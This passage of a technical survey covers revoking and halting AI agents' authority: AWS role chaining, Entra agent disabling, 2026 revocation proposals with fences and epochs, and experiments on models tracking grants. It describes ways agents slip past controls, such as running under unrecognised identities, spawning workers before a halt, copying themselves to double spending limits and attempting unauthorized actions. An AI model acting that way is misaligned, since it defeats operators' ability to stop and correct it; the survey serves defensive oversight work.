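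Until the change arrives, John's old session can still work in some places. A delay of a few minutes may not matter much if he is reading documents, but a program could delete thousands of files in that time.

The delay may also be longer than the 30-second margin. Suppose John renews his session at 9:01 in a Region that has not yet received the policy. AWS issued his new credentials after the cutoff, so the denial will not apply to them even when it arrives. Pressing the button again moves the cutoff forward and blocks the renewed session. An administrator dealing with a thief should therefore close off every way to start a session, then revoke the active sessions, and revoke again once the changes have had time to spread.

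### John's second role

A person can use one role's credentials to assume another role, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose John did this at 8:30. The denial the administrator attached to his first role at 9:00 covers only credentials issued for that role, so his session in the second role continues. As in the 1997 model, the denial blocks only the first link in the chain. AWS warns that people who have lost access through one role can keep working with stored credentials for a second one.

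One remedy is to revoke the second role's sessions too. The administrator must know which roles John could have entered, and everyone else who uses those roles has to start new sessions. A company with many AWS accounts can do this through a service control policy, which limits permissions across its accounts. These policies do not apply in the account that manages the others, so that account needs a separate denial.

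The other, more precise remedy is to deny access by "source identity", a value such as an email address that the company's sign-in system can attach to John's session when he first signs in. He cannot change it during the session, and AWS carries it over to any role he enters from there. One denial therefore blocks all his sessions, including the one in the second role, without affecting Mary. Administrators can also deny access by session name, but this is less reliable because John can choose a different name when he enters the second role.

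Source identity is similar to the label that Griffiths and Wade proposed for System R, which let a revocation follow a grant down the chain. The company has to set it up before a session starts, because an administrator cannot add it later. It also identifies only the start of the chain. If A's orchestrators B and C both work under A's source identity, a denial against that identity stops both of them and everything they started through further roles, so an administrator can't use it to stop only the agents below B.

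### Disabling an agent and deleting it

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own identities in the same company directory that holds employees' accounts. Each identity comes from a "blueprint", a parent definition that many agents can share. To use a service, an agent presents an access token, a temporary credential that Entra issues.

Microsoft recommends disabling an agent or blueprint to stop activity temporarily, for instance during an investigation, and deleting a blueprint to retire it and all its agents permanently.

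| | Disabling | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | the agent gets no new tokens, but its record stays | the record goes to a recycle bin for 30 days |
| A blueprint | its agents are blocked, and nobody can create new ones from it | the blueprint goes to the recycle bin, and a background task later deletes its agents |
| Undoing it | re-enabling restores access | restoring the blueprint does not restore agents that the task has already deleted |

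Deleting a blueprint is thus a cascade with a 30-day grace period, though Microsoft warns that hours or days can pass before the background task deletes the agents. Suppose someone deletes a blueprint with 40 agents on Monday and realizes the mistake on Tuesday. Restoring the blueprint is enough if the task has not run yet; otherwise, somebody must restore each of the 40 agents individually. According to Microsoft, the administration website has no button for this and the list of deleted items has no filter for agents, so the administrator has to identify them with a script or by name.

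After a blueprint is deleted, its agents may stop working before the cleanup task runs. Microsoft explains that agents have no credentials of their own and that the blueprint's credentials are used to obtain their tokens. Without the blueprint, the agents probably cannot get new tokens, but Microsoft's description of the cleanup does not confirm this. Microsoft confirms that disabling a blueprint blocks its existing agents, so disabling is the better choice in an emergency.

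Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about what happens to the user accounts that some agents have for services designed for people. The deletion guide includes these accounts in the automatic cleanup, but Microsoft states elsewhere that they remain in the directory, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them by hand. An administrator retiring a blueprint should therefore check for leftover accounts.

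### Children of a blueprint

A blueprint's children are the agents created from it, whether or not they have ever worked together. If agent D delegates a task to agent E, E does not become D's child in the directory. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes disabling as affecting only the chosen object, so disabling D does not disable E. Disabling D's blueprint would stop E only if E came from the same blueprint, and it would also stop every other agent created from that blueprint, including any doing unrelated work.

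To stop D and everything below it, an administrator has to check other records to find which agents D delegated to. The administration website can disable several agents together, but the administrator has to select them.

A company can also stop all its agents at once with rules that make Entra refuse them tokens. It needs three rules, because an agent can act under its own identity, through its own user account or on behalf of a person who has signed in to it. The rules leave the agents' records unchanged, so the company can lift the rules later. Microsoft advises first trying the rules in a mode that only reports what they would block, since existing agents may fail and other Microsoft products may depend on those agents.

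Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to run their agents under ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognize as agents. The rules cover only agent identities, so they do not stop an agent that runs under another kind of identity. This is similar to terry logging out to escape a denial in AFS.

An administrator who suspects an attack can disable the agent while investigating. Microsoft advises re-enabling the agent if the alarm was false, and replacing the credentials before re-enabling it if the attack was real. The credentials belong to the blueprint, so a thief who has them might also be able to obtain tokens for the blueprint's other agents, even after the first agent is disabled. Administrators can also mark an agent as compromised, but this blocks it only if the company already has a rule against high-risk agents.

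Each agent should have a sponsor, a person who is accountable for its purpose and access. Sponsors can disable their agents but must ask an owner or administrator to re-enable them, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This division is sensible because a sponsor who sees something alarming can act at once, and someone else has to agree before the agent starts again.

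If an agent's sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. As in a noncascading revocation, the agent keeps working and someone else becomes responsible for it. The manager may know as little about the agent as A knew about E, but Entra can email the manager about the change if the company has set this up.

### Tokens that the agent already has

Disabling an agent stops Entra from issuing it new tokens but, as with John's credentials, the tokens it already has may still work. An ordinary Entra access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). An agent that received a token at 9:59, a minute before an administrator disabled the agent, might be able to use it until 11:29.

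Microsoft's continuous access evaluation feature can end access sooner. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, disabling or deleting an application's identity can immediately revoke its tokens, and so can a high risk rating. But this works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data such as email and files, and developers have to opt in. Agent identities are technically a kind of application identity, but Microsoft does not specify there whether the feature covers them.

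Tokens under continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft relies on revocation events to end access early. This is reasonable if the service receiving the token acts on those events. A service that does not act on them may keep accepting a disabled agent's token until it expires, unless the service has a fence, meaning its own check that rejects actions relying on revoked authority.

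## Two 2026 proposals for revoking authority shared by AI agents

When an AI agent works for two orchestrators and one withdraws its grant, the agent should keep the access it has from the other. It should also stop acting on the authority it got from the first, even if some service would still accept its old token. VERA (Liu et al., August 2026) addresses the first requirement by making deletion exact. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) addresses the second with a protocol that combines a denial and a reassignment.

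Simpler designs delete everything below the agent that loses a grant. In March, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) proposed a protocol under which revoking a grant must also revoke everything that descends from it, and nobody can reverse the revocation. *xChk* (2026) describes a similar production system, in which deleting a parent agent also revokes all the agents below it and their API keys (the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves). Deleting everything below an agent is correct only if the agents form a tree, where none has more than one parent.

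### Revoking only what one grant supported

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a root gives authority to agents A and B. (A root is a source of authority that services accept from the outset, such as the user or the company.) A and B each pass the authority on to C, which passes it on to D. These letters are unrelated to the eight-grant example.

If A withdraws its grant to C, C and D should both keep their authority, because C still has B's grant and D still has C's. Deleting the subtree would remove authority from both, so B's work would fail even though B had revoked nothing.

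VERA defines the correct result with a formula. Let G be the graph of current grants, e the grant that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the set of agents that some chain of grants connects to a root. The agents that should lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − {e}).

An agent is in this set exactly when every chain that leads to it includes e. This is the same rule as System R's cascade, except that it ignores timestamps. Searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it, finds the set. This took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

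A system can also revoke too little. Suppose another company runs agent D, whose authority comes only from A through C. When A withdraws its grant to C, both C and D should lose their authority. A system that follows grants only among its own company's agents will revoke C's authority but leave D's in place.

Withdrawing several grants at once, as an administrator might after a credential theft, can cause the same mistake. In the first example, withdrawing either A's or B's grant to C affects nobody, but withdrawing both leaves C and D without authority. A system that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph would revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tried this method on nearly 40,000 sets of grants in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. A system can avoid the error by removing all the grants before it searches, or by updating the graph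 after each removal.

### A proof that another company can check

A service at another company may not have the whole graph, and it should not have to trust whoever announces a revocation. VERA therefore sends the service a list of the agents that lose authority and, for each agent that keeps authority, one chain of signed grants that starts at a root and contains no revoked grant. The service can check the signatures itself.

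A dishonest sender could still hide one of C's grants to make it look as if C had lost its authority. To prevent this, the company that runs C signs a list of every grant C has accepted, and the sender must include such a list for each agent that loses authority. A signed roster of all the agents that had authority before the revocation stops the sender from omitting an agent. In one test, the verifier rejected all 40 forged proofs that hid a surviving grant.

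Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took just under half a second. This is acceptable because the service does it only when a revocation arrives, not each time an agent uses a tool. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because the proofs contained about two-thirds as much data as the complete signed graph, and companies may not want to show each other that much about how their agents work together.

### What 500 replayed runs showed

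Liu and colleagues ran each of their 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, producing 500 traces (records of which agent had called which). They extracted 2,000 signed grants from the traces, then replayed the traces and withdrew grants one at a time. In 320 withdrawals, the agent that lost the grant had another parent. VERA preserved the agent in all 320 cases, whereas deleting the whole subtree always revoked it.

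The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 20 repeats were deterministic and the 320 cases probably amount to about 16 different ones. Both scores also follow from the definitions, since VERA keeps any agent that has another path and subtree deletion always removes such an agent.

The simpler methods' error rates are more informative. Across 1,960 withdrawals, subtree deletion revoked exactly the right agents in only 35.7%. A cascade limited to one company's agents was exactly right in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed a company boundary. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these rates may differ in practice.

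The researchers extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had more than one parent. But these graphs show the order in which steps can run, and a step that follows two others does not necessarily have authority from both.

### When one surviving path is not enough

VERA assumes that any one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. This suits a research agent that several orchestrators can use independently, but not an agent that needs several approvals. Suppose a payment agent may act only while both the finance and legal departments authorize it. If finance withdraws its approval, the agent should stop, but under VERA's formula the remaining path through legal would let it continue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such rules need a different formula.

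The formula also doesn't depend on why A withdrew its grant. If A did so because an attacker had hijacked C, C should lose B's grant too. When a key is stolen, the researchers consider it appropriate to revoke everything the agent holds, regardless of who granted it.

Delays are outside VERA's scope. It determines who should lose authority, and some other system has to deliver the news. The researchers suggest budgeting for the actions that services accept in the meantime with the expression

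v × (TTL + δ),

where v is the rate at which an agent acts, TTL is how long a service relies on a stored copy of the permissions, and δ is the time a revocation takes to arrive. An agent that performs five actions a second could get through 450 of them if the service keeps its copy for 60 seconds and the revocation takes another 30.

### Work that outlives its credentials

Even if a revocation arrived instantly, the agent might already have started a task that no longer needs its credentials. In a concrete version of Zhu and Wang's central example, A and B are two departments, each a root with its own authority, and C is a booking agent that works for both. An orchestrator acting for A reserves 40 hotel rooms and queues a message telling C to confirm and pay for them overnight.

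That afternoon the company cancels A's project. An administrator cancels the orchestrator's task, receives a confirmation, revokes the orchestrator's token, and sees its process exit. At midnight C still reads the message and pays for the rooms.

Deleting C would prevent the payment, but B would lose its booking agent. VERA would rightly leave C in place, since C has authority from B. But VERA does not track messages, so C could use that authority to finish a job that only A had ordered.

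The confirmation means little because cancellation is often only a request. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still finish normally (Model Context Protocol, *Tasks*). The program that requested the cancellation may delete its own records of the task immediately, so it might never detect that the task finished. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found more generally that cancellation in common agent frameworks does not reliably stop pending effects.

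An agent can't reliably enforce revocation by checking its own permissions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that a revocation can come after the agent's last check, so the service must use a fence to check again when it commits the action.

### Retiring an epoch

Zhu and Wang want to establish that a particular root can no longer cause anything new to happen, a state they call root-scoped quiescence. Each root has an epoch, a number that identifies its current period of authority. Every piece of work records the epoch of each root it relies on. Suppose root A is in epoch 4 when the company cancels the project.

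The protocol begins with a "cut". In a single transaction, the ledger that tracks roots marks A's epoch 4 as retired and moves the counter to 5. It also freezes two lists, one of every service and message channel that A's work could reach and one of every message that A's work has sent between services.

From then on, nobody can use epoch 4 to make new grants or enlarge existing ones. Moving the counter to 5 does not give A any new authority, which would require a new grant. But the cut does not stop work already under way. The message in C's queue still carries A's authority from epoch 4, and the hotel's payment service has not yet been notified that this epoch has ended.

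### Fences and the actions that slip past them

Each service that carries out actions then installs its own fence, which rejects anything that relies on A's epoch 4. The fence works like a denial, but it applies to the authority behind an action, whichever agent submits it. C can still make payments for B.

Services can't all install their fences at the same moment. Suppose the cut happens at 9:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence four seconds later. The service will accept a payment for A at 9:00:02 but reject one at 9:00:05. It only checks whether the payment or the fence came first in its own log, so the services' clocks do not have to agree.

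Once the fence is in place, the service issues a receipt for the first payment that identifies the payment, the authority behind it, and its place in the log before the fence. The service must also establish that the payment cannot lead to further actions under A's authority. The protocol does not undo the payment, so if A's department wants a refund, someone has to arrange it separately.

### Messages between two services

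Two services can each correctly report that they have no work left to do for A while a message is in transit between them. The first has sent the message and closed its task, and the second has not yet received it. An administrator who relied on the two reports would think the work had ended, but the message could still arrive and restart it.

Every message therefore has a unique identifier. The protocol compares the list of messages sent before the cut with the list of those that have been accounted for, and the two must match exactly. A message counts as accounted for in one of three ways:

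- the receiving service accepted it, and the work it started is on that service's own list;
- a fence rejected it;
- it expired under a deadline that the service enforces.

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel each other out.

### Rebinding shared work

Some of the work that relies on A's authority may be worth continuing. Suppose C is compiling a list of hotel prices that both departments use, and is working under A's authority because A asked first. B could authorize the same job.

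For each piece of work, the system records every minimal set of roots that can authorize it, and which of these sets the work currently relies on. For the price list, the sets are {A} and {B}. A joint conference that needs approval from both departments has only one set, {A, B}, so it must stop if either withdraws.

"Rebinding" moves a job from one set of authority to another. The new set must be on record as sufficient, exclude the retired epoch, and contain only current authority. The system makes a new authorization decision and switches the sets in a single transaction, so the job never relies on both sets at once or on neither. The job must stay the same and have no wider effects than before. If C has passed parts of the job to other agents, those parts do not automatically move to the new set.

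The noncascading revoke in databases is a precedent, but there the revoker takes over the grants. In this proposal, the work moves to another source of authority that is already sufficient. This prevents what Zhu and Wang call laundering, where C would finish A's job only because B still trusts C.

Rebinding shares a weakness with the database method. The fresh decision establishes that B's authority covers the job, but the definition does not require anyone in B's department to want the job done. An automatic check might approve 40 hotel rooms if B's authority were broad enough to cover them. A company would probably want a person to approve any rebinding that spends money.

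### Three verdicts

Once the fences are in place, each service sends a signed report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service on the list has reported, every required fence is up, and all of A's earlier work has stopped, moved to other authority or left an exact receipt.
- **Not-Quiescent:** the evidence identifies something that is still open, such as the message in C's queue.
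- **Indeterminate:** nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

If a task is known to be open and a report is also missing, the verdict is Not-Quiescent. The passage of time alone never changes a Not-Quiescent or Indeterminate verdict to Quiescent. If a service fails to answer for a week, the verdict remains Indeterminate, however likely it is that the service has no work left.

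Only the first verdict comes with a certificate, which establishes that no service on the list will accept another action that relies on A's epoch 4. Even then, C may still be running for B, and A's project may be half finished.

### Why some services can never pass

Suppose the orchestrator also used an outside email service that lets customers schedule messages. The service does not let anyone list the scheduled messages, and it has no fence. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can reliably certify such a service. Their argument compares two situations:

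1. The service has nothing left to do for A.
2. The service has one delayed action left, which will take effect tomorrow under A's authority.

The two cases look identical from outside because the service offers no way to see or block the delayed action. A verifier that receives the same evidence in both cases must respond in the same way. Certifying the service would be wrong in the second case, while never certifying it would miss a service that really has finished in the first. Choosing at random does not help, since the odds of certifying it would be the same in both cases, so the only safe verdict is Indeterminate.

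Either inspection or a fence would break the deadlock in this argument, but under the protocol a certificate requires both from services that carry out actions. A fence blocks later actions, and inspection accounts for those the service accepted earlier. A gateway in front of the email service would help only with new requests, because scheduled messages are already inside the service. A company that expects to need certificates could keep the schedule itself and send the service each email only when it is due.

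### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases, all of which ended as expected. In the most important cases, a separate worker process first scheduled an action under a root's authority. The researchers then intervened, and the worker acknowledged the cancellation but submitted the action anyway.

| Measures taken | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
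| Cancellation alone | 2 | accepted |
| Cancellation and a cut | 1 | accepted |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 2 | rejected |

The action and the order of events were the same each time, so the fence must have caused the difference. The fence also held when the researchers reloaded the ledger from storage, as after a restart, and when a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut tried to act on its outdated copy.

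The remaining cases tested other rules. When work relying on one root moved to another, the system accepted only the second root's current epoch. When an action needed both roots, presenting one was not enough. Two cases with missing evidence ended as Indeterminate.

A separately written program checked the records of all 17 cases and reached the same results. The researchers also altered records in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed the changes. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

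These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that real services can follow them. The tests ran locally, and the "actions" were entries in a file. A payment company, for example, would have to build a fence, recognize epochs and issue receipts before anyone could use the protocol with it.

The certificate is also reliable only if the list of services frozen at the cut is complete. If a listed service cannot provide evidence, the verdict is Indeterminate, which at least warns the administrator. But if a service was forgotten and left off the list, the verifier cannot detect that its report is missing, and could issue a certificate while a timer on that service is still set to go off. Zhu and Wang state a complete list as one of their proof's assumptions, and it may be the hardest one to meet in a company where agents can sign up for new services themselves.

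### One grant or a whole root

VERA withdraws a single grant, while Zhu and Wang's protocol retires everything that relies on a root's current epoch. In the eight-grant example, nobody loses authority under VERA when B withdraws its grant to D, but retiring A's epoch would end the authority of everyone from B to G. They could not rebind to their existing grants, which all come from A, so A would have to issue new ones under the next epoch.

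To stop only the work that came through B, the company would have to set up B and C as separate roots in advance. A finer-grained alternative would be to use VERA to determine which agents keep their authority, then use fences to stop the old work. The fences would have to recognize individual grants as well as epochs, and every action would have to be tagged with the chain of grants it relied on. Either way, the system needs detailed records, because it is impossible to tell from a list of current permissions which of them would survive a revocation, as Choi and colleagues show.

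### Agents that copy themselves

Rebinding becomes harder to control if agents can modify and copy themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two improved versions of itself. If each version inherits the agent's authority, the two can spend 200 units in total without either exceeding its limit. Under the paper's rules, the original must stop when the copies start, and the copies must share the original's unspent budget.

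Each version has exactly one parent for purposes of authority, so there is no second path of the kind VERA checks for. Revoking an ancestor disables every version that descends from it, including versions that were offline at the time, which a service will refuse when they next try to act. A disabled version can continue only if someone issues it a new grant from a root that does not depend on the revoked one. Restoring an old version from a backup does not restore its authority, because the system treats it as a new version even if its code is identical. Restoring it also does not recover money the old version spent.

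Pidlisnyi's *Agent Passport System (APS)* has also changed since March, when its rule was simply to revoke all descendants. The September version has sections on epochs and fences, moving work to a new root, and suspension as separate from revocation. It still lists work in progress among its open design questions.

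## What a system must remember to restore blocked access

A list of who has access today is enough to decide today's requests, but a system needs more information to decide whom to refuse after the next revocation or whose access to restore after a later grant. In ResidualAuth, Choi and colleagues worked out how much more it must remember, and found that in the worst case the amount differs little whether revocation deletes grants or keeps them.

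### Same access today, different answers tomorrow

In their example, an administrator gives a manager the right to post in a channel, with the grant option, and the manager grants the right to an AI agent. The agent then receives the same right again, from the administrator in one history and from the manager in the other.

Later the administrator revokes the manager's grant, and the agent tries to post. If the extra grant came from the administrator, the agent may post, because that grant is still valid. If it came from the manager, the system must refuse the attempt, because both of the agent's grants depended on the manager.

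Before the revocation, the same parties can post in both histories. In both, chains of grants also connect the administrator to the manager and the agent, and the manager to the agent. A system that saved only these facts would have to give the same answer for both histories, and one of the answers would be wrong.

If nobody could ever revoke anything, a list of who has access would be enough, since an extra grant to someone who already has access would never matter. With revocation, Choi and colleagues define what a system must keep by looking at what could happen next. For a history h, let

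ρ(h) = { z : every operation in h followed by z is valid },

where z is any later sequence of grants, revocations and uses. Two histories can share one stored state exactly when ρ is the same for both. The system doesn't have to store the grants word for word, but it must preserve every difference that could change a later decision.

There can be a great many such differences. Suppose an owner and N agents form a chain, each granting a right to the next. Someone can add a "shortcut", a grant that skips at least one agent, without changing who is connected to whom, because the chain already connects them. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts, each either present or absent, so at least

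2^(N(N−1)/2)

different states look the same. For ten agents that is about 35 trillion. A shortcut shows itself only when its recipient loses every other grant and still has access.

### Dormant grants

ResidualAuth compares two rules for grants whose grantor has lost authority. Under the persistent rule, a revocation removes only the grant it names. The grants below it stay on record as dormant grants, which have no effect unless their grantor regains authority. Under the cascading rule, the system deletes them too.

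In the eight-grant example, suppose B and C both revoke D's privilege. D, E, F and G lose access under either rule. The cascading rule also deletes D's grants to E and F and E's grant to G, while the persistent rule keeps all three as dormant grants. Suppose A, who hasn't heard about the revocations, then grants D the privilege again. Only D regains access under the cascading rule, but under the persistent rule E, F and G regain it along with D, although A may never have heard of them.

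This is convenient if the revocations were a mistake, because one command repairs most of the damage, but it is dangerous if D is an agent that somebody halted on purpose and the others are its subagents.

A dormant grant, like a blocked one, stays on record and can work again. It is inactive because it has lost its support, not because of a denial, and the system has to work this out from the other grants. It can take effect again without anyone lifting a denial, so nobody has to consider whether E should still have access. Dormancy also spreads further. B's denial against D in the 1997 database model did not affect F's access, but when D loses all support, every grant that depends on D becomes dormant.

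Dormant grants are also hard to remove. In the formal model, only the grantor can revoke a grant, and only while the grantor has authority. Nobody can revoke D's dormant grant to E unless somebody first restores D's authority, which would give E access until D revoked the grant. The software that Choi and colleagues built for their experiments avoids this problem by letting the owner or the original grantor revoke a grant at any time. A real system with dormant grants would need a similar rule.

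### Sixteen graphs or eleven

The smallest interesting case has an owner, two agents X and Y, and one right. Four grants are possible: owner to X, owner to Y, X to Y, and Y to X. Each is either on record or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 graphs. The persistent rule can produce all 16, and for any two of them, some later sequence of operations is valid starting from one but not from the other.

The cascading rule keeps a grant only while its grantor has access. That leaves 11 graphs:

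| | Grants on record | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | neither agent |
| 2 | owner to X | X |
| 3 | owner to Y | Y |
| 4 | owner to X, owner to Y | both |
| 5 | owner to X, X to Y | both |
| 6 | owner to Y, Y to X | both |
| 7 | owner to X, owner to Y, X to Y | both |
| 8 | owner to X, owner to Y, Y to X | both |
| 9 | owner to X, X to Y, Y to X | both |
| 10 | owner to Y, X to Y, Y to X | both |
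| 11 | all four | both |

The list of who has access is the same for all of the last eight graphs. Graphs 5 and 7 repeat the manager's case, with X as the manager and Y as the agent. If the owner revokes X's grant, Y loses access in graph 5 but keeps it in graph 7.

The five missing graphs all contain a dormant grant. One has grants from the owner to Y and from X to Y, but none to X. Suppose the owner grants X the right again and later revokes its own grant to Y. Y keeps access under the persistent rule, because the old grant from X has come back into effect. The cascading rule has already deleted that grant, so Y loses access.

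Choi and colleagues also report totals of 17 and 12, which include an extra rejection state that their formal system enters after any invalid operation and never leaves. A service that rejects an invalid operation and keeps running doesn't need this state.

### How little deletion saves

The formulas in ResidualAuth give the following numbers of graphs for one right:

| Agents | No revocation | One grantor per agent | Cascading rule | Persistent rule |
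|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 29 | 332 | 512 |
| 4 | 16 | 212 | 47,861 | 65,536 |

Each of N agents can receive a grant from the owner or from any of the other N−1 agents, so there are N² possible grants and 2^(N²) possible graphs under the persistent rule. Recording which graph applies takes N² bits. The cascading rule allows fewer graphs but barely reduces the memory needed. With four agents, it allows 47,861 graphs instead of 65,536, but a fixed-length code still needs 16 bits.

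With more agents, the saving becomes negligible, because in nearly all possible graphs every agent has a chain from the owner and a cascade deletes nothing. Under either rule, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the memory the system may need.

This is a worst case, in which any agent may grant to any other. Deletion saves more where grants are few and a revocation leaves many of them without support. A limit on the number of grantors helps too. With at most Δ grantors per agent, the cascading rule needs memory that grows in proportion to

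N Δ log(eN/Δ).

If each agent has only one grantor, this is roughly N log N, but an agent can't then have two independent sources of authority. VERA's main purpose was to protect agents with two such sources.

The memory needed is small by database standards. For 1,000 agents and one right, N² bits come to 125 kilobytes. An actual system would need more, because real records also hold names, dates and conditions, and the model leaves out groups and denials. Even so, stopping old grants from taking effect again without review is a better reason to delete them than saving space.

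### When agents keep their own notes

The same amount of detail is a bigger problem for a language model that relies on a short summary. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how accurate such a summary can be. Suppose m shortcuts are each equally likely to be present or absent, and the summary retains at most b bits of information about them. If someone then asks about a shortcut chosen at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

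h⁻¹(1 − b/m),

where h is the binary entropy function, a measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. A summary that retains half the information must lead to a wrong answer at least 11% of the time. Longer reasoning can't get below this limit unless the model obtains new information.

The researchers tested four open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, on 16 pairs of histories like the manager's. A model scored on a pair only if it answered both halves correctly, so a model that always allows the request would get half the individual decisions right but score zero.

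| Information given | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-token extract of events | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The extract and a trusted current decision | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| The extract and a placebo decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models received a trusted decision on whether the authorization record allowed the current request. Their high scores therefore show that they follow a correct answer when given one, but don't establish whether they can work it out themselves.

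The low scores don't show that models are unable to work out the answer. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history of events but none from the short extract. The two halves of each pair had identical extracts, so no model could have told them apart from the extract alone.

In another experiment, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 wrote their own notes. Each model read 64 events in batches of eight and could see only its previous notes and the next batch. The notes could hold 1,024 tokens, which was always enough for the complete record. Each model then answered questions about 96 pairs, using its own notes, the full history or a correct record of grants.

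| Information used to answer | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| A correct record | 94 | 88 |

Some notes kept a grant but dropped the earlier grant that supported it, so the software could not reconstruct the chain. This error spoiled Gemma's notes in all 32 pairs that involved a cascade. In 30 of the 32 pairs where grants had expired, Gemma's notes had enough information to answer the test questions, but the model itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly, a problem that better notes would not have fixed.

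### Keeping the record outside the agents

These results strongly support keeping the record of grants in a separate system that agents can't edit. As Choi and colleagues point out, the information still has to be stored somewhere. But a database can apply each grant and revocation exactly, while a model rewriting its notes may lose one. Zhu and Wang also keep the record outside the agents in their work on self-modifying software, where an agent that can rewrite its own code could otherwise approve its own authority.

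Letting agents choose when to consult the record isn't enough. In one test, Qwen3.6 with reasoning mode on looked up the current decision in only 24 of 64 cases. It completed all 24 correctly, but answered the other 40 from the extract alone.

This is another reason to put a compulsory check at the service that carries out the action. Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two separate sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set without the check, and none did in the set with it. That result is true almost by definition, because the check had access to the correct answer. The check didn't improve the model's judgment, so an agent that wrongly refuses a permitted task will still refuse it.

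The check also needs the identity of the agent making the request. If many agents share one service account, the check can't distinguish an agent whose grant is dormant from one whose grant is in force, even with a complete record. A mechanism the agents can't bypass has to attach each agent's identity to its requests.

To restore access, a system needs more than a complete record of grants. Zhou and Zhang argue that it must also track how much of a task's limit remains and which requests have unknown outcomes. Suppose an agent is allowed to buy one item, sends the order and gets no reply. Its owner then revokes the grant, which stops the agent from trying again but doesn't show whether the shop accepted the order. If the owner later restores the grant and the system has no record of the order, the agent might buy a second item.

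## Halting a tree of subagents by deletion, reassignment and denial

Suppose a human operator runs two AI orchestrators, P and Q, to maintain a company's software. The operator owns the code repository and gives each orchestrator the right to change the files in it. P passes this right to two subagents, S1 and S2. Q also passes it to S2, which fixes failing tests for both orchestrators. S1 starts a worker, W, and gives it the right too. Then P starts writing patches with security flaws, and the operator has to halt it.

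The case is hypothetical, but the published rules for each method largely determine how it would turn out. Every grant carries the grant option, and the order is as follows:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | operator to P |
| 20 | operator to Q |
| 30 | P to S1 |
| 40 | P to S2 |
| 50 | Q to S2 |
| 60 | S1 to W |

The operator acts at time 70. For now the only question is who can still change files, since a program can keep running after it loses its access.

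### Who can still change files

If the operator revokes P's right with cascade, the system deletes four grants: the operator's to P, both of P's, and S1's to W. Q can still work, and so can S2, because it has a grant from Q.

A noncascading revocation removes only P. The operator becomes the grantor for S1 and S2. W keeps its access because the new grant to S1 keeps the time of the original grant.

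Under the 1997 database model, a denial on P alone has the same immediate effect on access. However, P stays on record as the grantor for S1 and S2 but can no longer revoke them.

The operator could also deny every agent below P by name. If the list is complete, P, S1, S2 and W all stop, and only Q can change files. Q then can't rely on S2, even though Q had no part in the problem. If the operator doesn't know about W, W keeps its access, because S1 authorized it before the denial.

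To deny everything that derives its authority from P, a service must examine the chain of grants behind each request and refuse the request if the chain contains P. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system that could support this. It checks an agent's identity and inherited authority at each request, using a graph of who delegated to whom. A grant in the graph can carry a condition, such as an expiry time, and the system ignores the grant whenever the condition is false. An operator could give every grant to P a condition that becomes false when P is halted, which would disable P and every agent that depends on it.

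| Method | P | Q | S1 | S2 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading revocation | no | yes | no | yes, through Q | no |
| Noncascading revocation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Denial on P alone | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Denials on P, S1, S2 and W by name | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Denial on every chain through P | no | yes | no | yes, through Q | no |

S2 could use Q's authority to finish a job from P unless the services apply the fences and rebinding rules that Zhu and Wang proposed.

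### Four complications

W may have started another worker, X, with a new identity before the halt. A cascade deletes X's grant, and a denial on every chain through P blocks X, even if the operator doesn't know that X exists. Under the other methods, X keeps working. An operator who denies agents by name should start at the top of the tree, because an agent can't make valid new grants once it is denied. Even so, W might start several more workers before the operator denies it.

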